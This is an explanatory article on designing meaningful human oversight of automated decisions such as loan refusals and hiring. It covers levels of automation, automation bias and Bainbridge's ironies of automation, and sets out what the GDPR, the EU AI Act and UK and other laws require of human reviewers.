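# Designing meaningful human oversight of high-stakes automated decisions

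## What human oversight is and where the person stands

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people watch a computer system that makes or shapes decisions, and can correct or stop it. For example, a radiologist checks software that reads scans, and a caseworker reviews a computed benefit entitlement before the office cuts a payment. A safety driver in a self-driving car does a similar job at higher speed. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The reviewer is the person who checks an output, before or after it takes effect, and the decision subject is the person whom the decision concerns.

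Engineers and psychologists studied human oversight of automated systems in control rooms, cockpits and undersea vehicles long before the current wave of AI, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from their work.

### Watching and stepping in

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and outputs, and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. "Deliberately" means that an organisation has to appoint the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure, so a colleague who happens to notice a wrong output does not count as oversight. Oversight succeeds when it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a person sign every decision does not count as success unless it has that effect.

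To monitor, a person needs the relevant information, and must notice it and read it correctly. To intervene, the person needs authority, skill, willingness and an available action that would help. Someone who spots an error but lacks the access rights to change it cannot prevent its effects. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts two further conditions from Sarah Sterz and her co-authors that organisation charts tend to leave out: overseers must be in control of themselves (not exhausted or drunk, for example), and they must want to do the job properly.

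The least demanding aim of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe is handover, where a person takes over once the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. Error detection is more demanding, because the system keeps producing outputs and the person has to spot the bad ones and decide whether to override them, meaning reject or change them. The most demanding aim is synergy, where person and system together do better than either would alone. A reviewer who rejected every output would catch every error but also throw out every correct answer, so synergy depends as much on leaving good outputs alone as on changing bad ones. An organisation that has not decided which aim it wants will have trouble judging whether its reviewers are doing well.

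Oversight also happens at different distances from the individual case. In radiology, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting an AI-generated report for one patient. A designer provides systemic oversight by watching for drift in the model's performance over many scans and eventually retraining it. An officer provides compliance oversight by using patient reports to order retraining because the hospital has legal or contractual duties. If a system treats one group of patients worse than another, the problem may not show in any single scan, and only someone with the aggregate figures will find it. The people doing each kind of oversight therefore have to communicate. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same mistake can correct each report, but someone else has to repair the model. A radiologist may also fill the roles of both user and overseer within the same minute.

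Gaube and colleagues turned this scheme into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed a risk that two appointed overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The four applications did not test whether oversight designed with the template catches more errors.

### Ten levels and four functions

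How much of a decision a person still makes is a matter of degree. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book on the field, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. In the form in which later writers usually print it, the scale runs roughly like this:

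| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among them and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Takes it or finds another |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts unless a veto comes within a set time | Vetoes, or lets it pass |
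| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its program calls for it | Learns of some actions |
| 10 | Acts without reference to any person | Has no part |

Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, though the same book adds that it was never meant to in the original report. A more serious limitation for judging oversight is that a single number doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A system may gather and analyse information without any human involvement but leave the choice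 to a person, and calling it "level 4" would describe only the choice.

### One loan application, three arrangements

People who write about oversight more often speak of a loop, meaning the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and ask where the person stands in relation to it. An invented case makes the positions easier to compare. A woman asks her bank for a €12,000 loan to replace her work van. The bank's system pulls her account history and credit file (gathering), estimates a 31% chance that she will default (analysing), rejects the application because the bank's limit is 20% (choosing), and sends her a letter (acting). The refusal is a mistake, because the credit file includes an unpaid debt that belongs to another woman with the same name and date of birth.

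With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it, which corresponds to level 5 or below. A loan officer sees the 31%, the recommendation to refuse, and the main reasons, including "unpaid debt". She can approve the loan, refuse it, or ask the applicant for documents. If she handles forty files in an eight-hour day, she has twelve minutes for each, which is enough to read the screen and make a phone call if something prompts her to.

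With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as at levels 6 and 7. Suppose the bank now handles 3,000 applications a day and sends the letters out every hour. The supervisor sees running totals, the refusal rate and a list of files that the software has flagged as unusual. She can pull a file, hold back the letters or halt the system. If she tried to read every application, she would have less than ten seconds for each. She would probably notice if refusals had doubled since the morning, but she would probably miss the woman with the van, because her file looks like an ordinary refusal and the software hasn't flagged it.

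When the human is out of the loop, nobody supervises the system while it runs. The system refuses the application in a second, and the applicant is the first person to see the decision. She can complain, and an auditor may check a sample of refusals at the end of the quarter, so systemic and compliance oversight can exist without real-time oversight. However, these checks come after the refusal, and the van may have been sold to someone else by then.

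Time pressure can move a reviewer between the first two positions without any change in the rules, so the boundary between them is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which four groups of three specialists in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, or just under fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this both ineffective and frustrating. They preferred selective approaches, such as working out where the AI was weak and looking there, or concentrating on borderline grades. The groups were small and the workshops collected experiences rather than error counts, so they don't show whether selective checking found more mistakes. But a university that assigned someone to check the grades under these conditions would in practice get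 a check of only a sample of them.

### Deciding on somebody else's analysis

The loan officer in the loop has the strongest position of the three, yet she will probably refuse the loan. She makes the final choice, so the bank can truthfully report that a human made the decision, but everything she knows about the applicant comes from data gathering and analysis done before the case reached her. The other woman's debt appears on the officer's screen as a line of text that looks exactly like a genuine entry. Even if she is careful, experienced and willing to disagree with the software, she may see no reason to.

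In Gaube and colleagues' terms, monitoring has failed because its first precondition, the availability of information, is not met. They warn that such oversight can create an illusion of control. The solution is a source of information that does not pass through the system, which here could be as simple as a call to the applicant.

Automation bias is a different problem, although the outcome may look the same in the file. It is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what the system fails to flag. Suppose the screen also shows the address attached to the debt, in a town where the applicant has never lived. An officer who has this evidence but clicks "refuse" without reading it shows the first form of the bias. An officer who passes a plainly doubtful application because no warning came up shows the second.

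This distinction matters for design because extra information can help a reviewer who relied on the system because they had nothing else to go on, but it does little for one who has stopped looking. Often both problems are present, and nobody can tell from the record which one caused the reviewer to miss the error.

### The better the system, the weaker the check

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that reviewers are likely to do worse with a reliable system, even though it leaves them few errors to find. She was writing about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but then leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

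Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator changes the state of a plant smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, yet has to take over when something unusual is wrong and the plant needs more skill than usual to control. Knowledge fades as well, because people easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

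Even a skilled person needs to understand the current situation. She noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this. Steady watching does not provide that understanding either, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems*, also published in 1983, described the same kind of job, with very high responsibility and very little to do.

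Later researchers called the result the out-of-the-loop performance problem, meaning that people who have been supervising automation are handicapped when they must take over from it. The name is a little misleading, because these people are usually still formally in or on the loop. They have lost some of their skill and situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is going on and what will happen next. Their attention slackens, they receive information passively instead of working things out, and the automation changes the feedback they get. In one experiment, an expert system, a program built on coded specialist knowledge, took over a navigation task and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. This is why researchers are interested in the middle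 of the ten-level scale. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels in a dynamic control task, as a way of keeping the operator involved instead of handing each task wholly to the person or the machine.

Only part of this seems to carry over to an office. A loan officer has no manual control skill to lose, and the half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing happens. That describes the work of a supervisor on the loop better than that of an officer who opens a new file every twelve minutes. The argument about knowledge does carry over. An officer who has never assessed an application unaided has had little chance to learn what a wrong assessment looks like, and she will not learn it from reviewing either if nobody tells her how her past decisions turned out. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a central dilemma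 for AI too, since using the system may erode the expertise needed to oversee it.

Bainbridge had another objection, more basic than those about practice and attention. An organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than a person, then asks the person to check that it is doing the job well, a task she called impossible. The computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, and if human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to approve the computer's. The argument is strong where the reviewer has the same information as the system and less capacity to process it, but much weaker where the reviewer knows or can find out something the system cannot. The loan officer with a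 telephone is in that position if the bank gives her the time to use it.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that idea was rejected. A bank could do something similar by having its officers decide some applications before they see the score. She also thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control. If a person must monitor the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by a method and at a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. She expected the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, to require the most spending on training.

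## Finding out what European law requires of the reviewer

Two European laws apply to the loan officer's work, and they ask different things about her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a computer takes about people without meaningful human involvement. Under that law the bank has to find out whether the officer's part in the decision is large enough to count. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, assumes that somebody will oversee a high-risk system, and regulates how the supplier builds it and whom the bank puts in charge. A bank can follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still break the GDPR, so it needs to check both. (The United Kingdom inherited the GDPR's rule and has since rewritten it.)

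### Five questions under Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads this as a prohibition that binds an organisation even if nobody complains, although the wording suggests a right that somebody has to claim. A designer therefore has to settle five questions before the system goes live: whether there is a decision, whether it is solely automated, whether its effects are serious enough, which exception permits it, and which safeguards follow. If the answer to any of the first three is no, Article 22 does not apply, though the rest of the GDPR still does.

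The main issue in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which the Court decided in December 2023, was whether a credit agency makes a decision when it calculates a score. A lender had refused an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had arrived at it. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal of a bank loan almost every time. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its score, and the lender would owe the applicant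 an explanation it did not have.

Whether a decision is solely automated depends on what the person in the process really does. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), usually known as WP251, gives the view of the national data protection authorities. Human involvement counts if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the computer's result without any actual influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. The authorities also expect the organisation to record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, the risk study that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data.

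The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a test of this kind to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud, and said that its risk team had investigated the cases and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show what its staff knew and were qualified to do, or that they had influenced the outcome. It regarded their part as little more than symbolic. In a parallel case, the same court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers information about automated decisions that used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. The main lesson of the Uber ruling for a designer is that having people in the process is not enough unless the company can later show what they did.

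A decision has legal effects if it changes a person's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or withdrawing a benefit. WP251's criteria for "similarly significant" effects include whether the decision seriously affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the impact lasts, and whether the decision excludes or discriminates against the person. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so a bank will rarely avoid Article 22 by arguing that its decisions lack such effects.

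If the answer to all three questions is yes, the decision is lawful only under one of three exceptions: it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The authorities interpret "necessary" strictly. They say an organisation cannot rely on the contract exception if another effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal, although they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software for a first sift. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if an applicant has no other way of getting the loan. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, must meet further conditions.

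Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. (Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.) The authorities expect the reviewer to reassess all the data, including anything new the applicant supplies, and to have the power to change the result. So a reviewer needs much the same powers after a decision as before it.

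A bank that openly automates its decisions has to offer human intervention on request, but if an officer is meaningfully involved from the start, Article 22 does not apply and the bank owes none of its safeguards. This gives organisations an incentive to appoint an officer, call her involvement meaningful and provide no route for complaints. If a court later finds that her involvement was token, the organisation has been taking solely automated decisions without the required safeguards, and possibly without an exception that permits them.

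An applicant can hardly contest a decision that she does not understand. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of a credit agency's automated check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. An agency that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the applicant's right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

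### A clerk who almost always follows the score

Suppose the bank in the van loan example buys credit scores from an agency instead of estimating default risks itself. A clerk signs every refusal. In one year, 1,000 applications score below the bank's cut-off, and she approves four of them. The agency's score and the bank's refusal may each count as an automated decision, so the five questions have to be asked about both.

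| Question | The agency's score | The bank's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Yes, if the bank draws strongly on the score; 996 refusals in 1,000 suggest that it does | Yes |
| Is it solely automated? | Yes, since nobody at the agency looks at the applicant's case | Depends on what the clerk does before she signs |
| Are the effects serious? | Yes, because the score largely settles whether the applicant gets the loan | Yes |
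| Which exception applies? | Consent, a law, or necessity for the loan contract | The same three, if the refusal is solely automated |
| Which safeguards follow? | The agency must offer human intervention and a way to contest the score | The bank must do so for the refusal, if it is solely automated |

The answer about the clerk is uncertain, and the figure of four in 1,000 does not resolve it. One clerk might open each file, look at the score and sign within ten seconds. Another might check the credit file against the application, telephone anyone whose file looks odd, and come to the same 996 refusals because the score is usually right. Under WP251, only the first clerk's refusals are solely automated. A very low override rate is therefore a reason to look more closely at how the clerk works, but it doesn't by itself prove that the refusals are solely automated.

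Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, take a stricter view of the second clerk. On their reading, the test in SCHUFA is whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one before it, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a bank may meet all of the AI Act's oversight requirements, with staff who know about automation bias, and still take an automated decision under Article 22. The European data protection authorities had been more hopeful in a 2021 joint opinion, writing that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22.

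The judgment seems to settle less than Laux and Ruschemeier's reading suggests. The Court attributed an automated decision to the agency, and did not have to rule on whether the lender's own refusal was solely automated. Carried to its limit, their reading would also make every reliable score an automated decision, since careful people tend to follow advice that is usually right. But their reading is the safer one to plan for. The bank loses little by assuming that the score counts as a decision and agreeing with the agency in advance who explains the score and who handles challenges to it.

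That agreement would matter to the woman with the van, because the clerk can approve her loan despite the false debt, but only the agency can remove the debt from its file. If the agency does not, the next lender will see it. The exception in the GDPR refers to a contract between the person and "a" controller, so the agency may be able to rely on her loan contract with the bank, but it would still have to show that automated scoring was necessary for that contract. In SCHUFA the Court left it to the German court to check whether a German legal provision on scoring could serve as the authorisation.

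### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to fewer systems than Article 22 of the GDPR does. The Act covers AI systems, which are roughly those that infer from their input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that some automated decision-making systems do not meet this definition. A program that adds up points from a fixed table and refuses every applicant who scores below 50 probably falls outside the Act, but its refusals are still solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

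Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law (Annex I), or because Annex III lists its use. The uses in Annex III include credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on public benefits. Classification depends on the intended purpose that the provider (the company that develops or markets the system) describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. According to the draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its sales material promotes them.

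Under this approach, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. A program that recommends refusals to an officer has the same purpose as one that sends refusal letters itself, which is to judge whether people are creditworthy. Article 14 confirms this by expressly mentioning high-risk systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, and one of its conditions depends on human review. It covers systems that look for patterns in past decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this because a system meant only to support people can still sway them. The provider also assesses its own system, no authority checks that assessment before launch, and the oversight rules of Article 14 do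 not apply to exempt systems. An ordinary credit-scoring system cannot qualify for the exemption, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. They are not binding and cover only classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties, so a designer can use the draft to check whether Article 14 applies but will learn little about how to comply. Anyone who relies on the wording should check whether the Commission has since adopted a final version.

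The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The EU postponed them through the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, which it adopted on 29 June 2026 according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Systems already on the market before a cut-off date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The draft guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the old starting date, so an organisation with a system placed on the market after that date should check the current text of Article 111. The bank must already comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

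### What the provider has to build

Article 14 is mostly addressed to the provider. The text in force, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, first requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build these measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, here the bank) to carry out, or do both.

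The fourth paragraph lists five things that the provider must enable the reviewer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. The loan officer would need to know, for example, that the system cannot tell apart two people with the same name and date of birth.
- Remain aware of the possibility of automation bias.
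- Interpret the output correctly. An officer who sees "31%" has to know, for instance, what period the estimate covers.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

A bank may be able to stop its system safely just by holding back the letters. This is harder for a benefits office, because stopping the system may also stop payments to people who depend on the money. The designer has to decide beforehand what the safe state is.

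These four paragraphs require the provider to make certain actions possible. They don't require a person to approve each output, so a supervisor on the loop may be enough if that is proportionate to the risk. Her bank would still have to consider Article 22 of the GDPR, under which refusals she never sees are very likely to count as solely automated. The paragraphs also don't set a share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a system can meet all their requirements even if its reviewers approve everything.

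The fifth paragraph is stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, one of them may be the person who operates the system, and it can be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. The value of the second check depends on how independent it is of the first. If each person would miss one false match in five and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss one in 25. But two people looking at the same blurred image will often make the same mistake, and someone who knows a colleague has confirmed the match may look less carefully.

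The requirement to have two reviewers does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Because of the exemption, a police force or border agency has to check its national law to find out whether it needs one reviewer or two.

### What the deployer has to add

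Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The Act sets no minimum hours of training or maximum caseload. The duty overlaps with WP251, which also calls for authority and competence. But the data protection authorities also ask whether the person considered all the relevant data in the case, so a well-qualified officer who signs without reading might formally satisfy Article 26(2) but fail under the GDPR.

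Automation bias appears by name in the list of what the provider must enable, but Article 26 doesn't mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier think this puts the duty in the wrong place, or at least in only one of the right places. Psychologists have linked the bias to tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload, task complexity, screen design, the information shown on the screen, accountability for the outcome, and the social environment at work. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bank controls most of the rest. It decides whether the officer handles 40 files a day or 200, whether she has been trained, and whether her manager asks for reasons each time she disagrees with the system.

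The criticism is right about the wording, but the gap is somewhat smaller than it first looks. The provider may identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and must describe them in its instructions for use, which the deployer has to follow. A provider could therefore write that no officer should review more than forty files a day. It has little reason to, because the limit would make its product more expensive to use, and it knows less about the bank's staff than the bank does. The Act also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures. So a provider can use the instructions to pass on some responsibility for workload, but it is unlikely to face much pressure to do so.

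Laux and Ruschemeier would close the gap by reading the two articles together. If the legislator thought automation bias important enough to name in Article 14, the "competence, training and support" in Article 26(2) should include any measures the deployer can take against it. They call this reading plausible, but no court judgment has been cited to support it. A cautious bank would adopt it anyway, because it needs the same measures to show meaningful involvement under the GDPR.

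Awareness of automation bias is also a weak goal. A provider could treat the duty as mere notification and put a sentence about the bias on the login screen. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this cannot be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so the measures have to make the bias less likely. Halving an officer's caseload may reduce the bias without making her more aware of it, but the text does not clearly require this.

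They also warn that a provider who wants to be safe may design the system so that reviewers reject too many outputs rather than too few. The Act names no other psychological bias, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. The extra mistakes would harm both the bank and the applicants whom the system had rightly approved.

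### Proving that a reviewer relied too much

A provider or deployer that fails to meet its duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). An authority would first have to prove the failure, which is difficult for automation bias. One wrong approval is weak evidence, since the officer may have examined the file and made an honest mistake. Psychologists usually establish a bias by experiment over many decisions, and repeating an office's work as an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive.

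Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to rely instead on expert witnesses who examine the conditions of the work. An expert could check what the reviewers had learned about automation bias and the time stamps on their decisions. If the log shows that an officer closed 300 files in a row in under ten seconds each, that is stronger evidence than her statement that she read them. The Act's duties on record-keeping and technical documentation matter because without those records the expert has nothing to examine. An honest deployer may also need the log to show that its reviewers did their work.

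It is also often unclear what the right decision would have been. In a hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider treats its system as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the output fails the provider's test, but the numbers are so small that selecting one more woman would have reversed the result. The reviewer may reasonably judge the selection fair. She isn't bound by the provider's threshold either, since she has to protect the candidates' rights under EU discrimination law, which relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. If it is unclear whether she should have overridden the system, it is hard to show that automation bias stopped her from doing so.

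### What may still change

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Such a list would go in EN 18229-1, the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been developing. No standard on the subject had been published when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in 2025. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, but only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's *Official Journal*. Readers can check there whether a standard, even a finished one, has this effect yet.

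The GDPR is also under revision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording, which turns the right into a permission, so that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if one of the three exceptions applies. The more important change was to the contract exception, which would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present a bank will struggle to argue that it needs full automation if its staff could make the decision themselves. The proposal would have removed that obstacle. The Commission did not propose to replace the article's third paragraph, so applicants would have kept their right to human intervention afterwards.

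The Council, which represents the member states, dropped this amendment from its compromise draft of 20 February 2026, leaving Article 22 as it is. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that had opposed the change, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By June, the open issues in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026) were trade secrets, cookie consent and incident reporting, not Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), does not mention Article 22 among the changes to the GDPR, which suggests that the deletion survived.

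The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Negotiations can begin once it does, according to another law firm's survey, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), dated 24 November. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments by the summer, and Barczentewicz, in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, expected the talks to run into 2027. The Commission's wording could return during those talks. Until the two institutions agree on a new text, the present Article 22 applies, and a bank that wants to automate its refusals has to show that it needs to automate them.

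## Finding out what the law requires outside the European Union

Since 5 February 2026, the United Kingdom has allowed most solely automated decisions about people, provided that the organisation offers human intervention afterwards. A bank in London, for example, no longer has to show that it needs to automate its refusals. California, by contrast, adopted a law in September 2026 that requires employers to involve a person before they dismiss somebody mainly on a computer's recommendation. A designer who works in several countries has to find out what triggers the duty to involve a person under each law, when that person must act, and what they must be able to do.

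| Rule | What triggers it | When a person acts | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Afterwards, on request | Not specified |
| California, SB 947 | Primary reliance on a system for discipline or dismissal (sole reliance is banned) | Before the decision | Corroborate the output with evidence |
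| California, privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Afterwards, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Interpret the output, weigh other information, change the decision |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal system that assists or replaces an official's judgment | Before the decision, at the two higher impact levels | Make the final decision |
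| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | A solely automated decision with a major effect | After the person refuses it | Not specified |
| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | A fully automated decision with a significant effect | After the person refuses it | Process the decision again |
| Brazil, General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | A solely automated decision that affects the person's interests | Afterwards, on request | Not specified; the reviewer need not be human |

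The trigger matters most, because an organisation can often avoid it by changing its procedure slightly. Suppose a warehouse system records how long each worker's scanner is idle, and recommends dismissal after three shifts with more than an hour of idle time. It recommends dismissing a woman whose supervisor had sent her to unload lorries, which needs no scanner. Her manager could sign the dismissal letter at once, check the scanner log first, or ask the supervisor what happened. Only asking the supervisor would uncover the mistake, because the log is accurate.

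### Britain allows automation and adds safeguards

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that the change does not apply to earlier decisions. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. To fully automate a significant decision that uses such data, an organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that makes the decision necessary or authorises it. Whatever the type of data, the Act also bars full automation if the organisation relies even partly on Article 6(1)(ea), the legal basis for "recognised legitimate interests" such as preventing crime.

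Within these limits, an organisation may fully automate a significant decision if it tells the person affected about it and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act doesn't specify what training, time or powers the intervening person needs, although ministers can add requirements by regulation.

A decision is solely automated under Article 22A if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A review after the warehouse has sent the letter is therefore too late to count. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as performance at work. The idle-time record is a form of profiling, so a manager who adds nothing to it would struggle to show meaningful involvement.

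The same Act uses a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, so an override button that nobody ever presses might be enough to take a decision outside that definition. Ordinary employers cannot rely on this test, because their staff must be meaningfully involved, not just have the chance to be. Under a different exception, the police may withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

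British organisations have less reason than European ones to pretend that a person made the decision, because a British bank that calls its clerk's involvement meaningful avoids only the four safeguards, while a European bank avoids a prohibition. A British bank that already handles complaints well may find it cheaper to automate openly than to pay someone to sign. But an employer that rejects thousands of candidates still gains a good deal by pretending, because it would otherwise have to inform all of them and reopen cases on request.

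### When a manager's click does not count

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found this happening in recruitment. Most of the employers it dealt with believed that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. But according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the answers or scores of low-scoring candidates.

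The ICO illustrates this with a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she made them. So one recruitment round can include both solely automated decisions and decisions that a person has properly reviewed.

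In the ICO's contrasting example, a recruiter is meaningfully involved because they review every score, profile and set of answers, and can also consult information such as CVs. More generally, the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the scoring model does not count, because that happens long before anyone applies. An employer can either review each candidate properly or accept that its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards.

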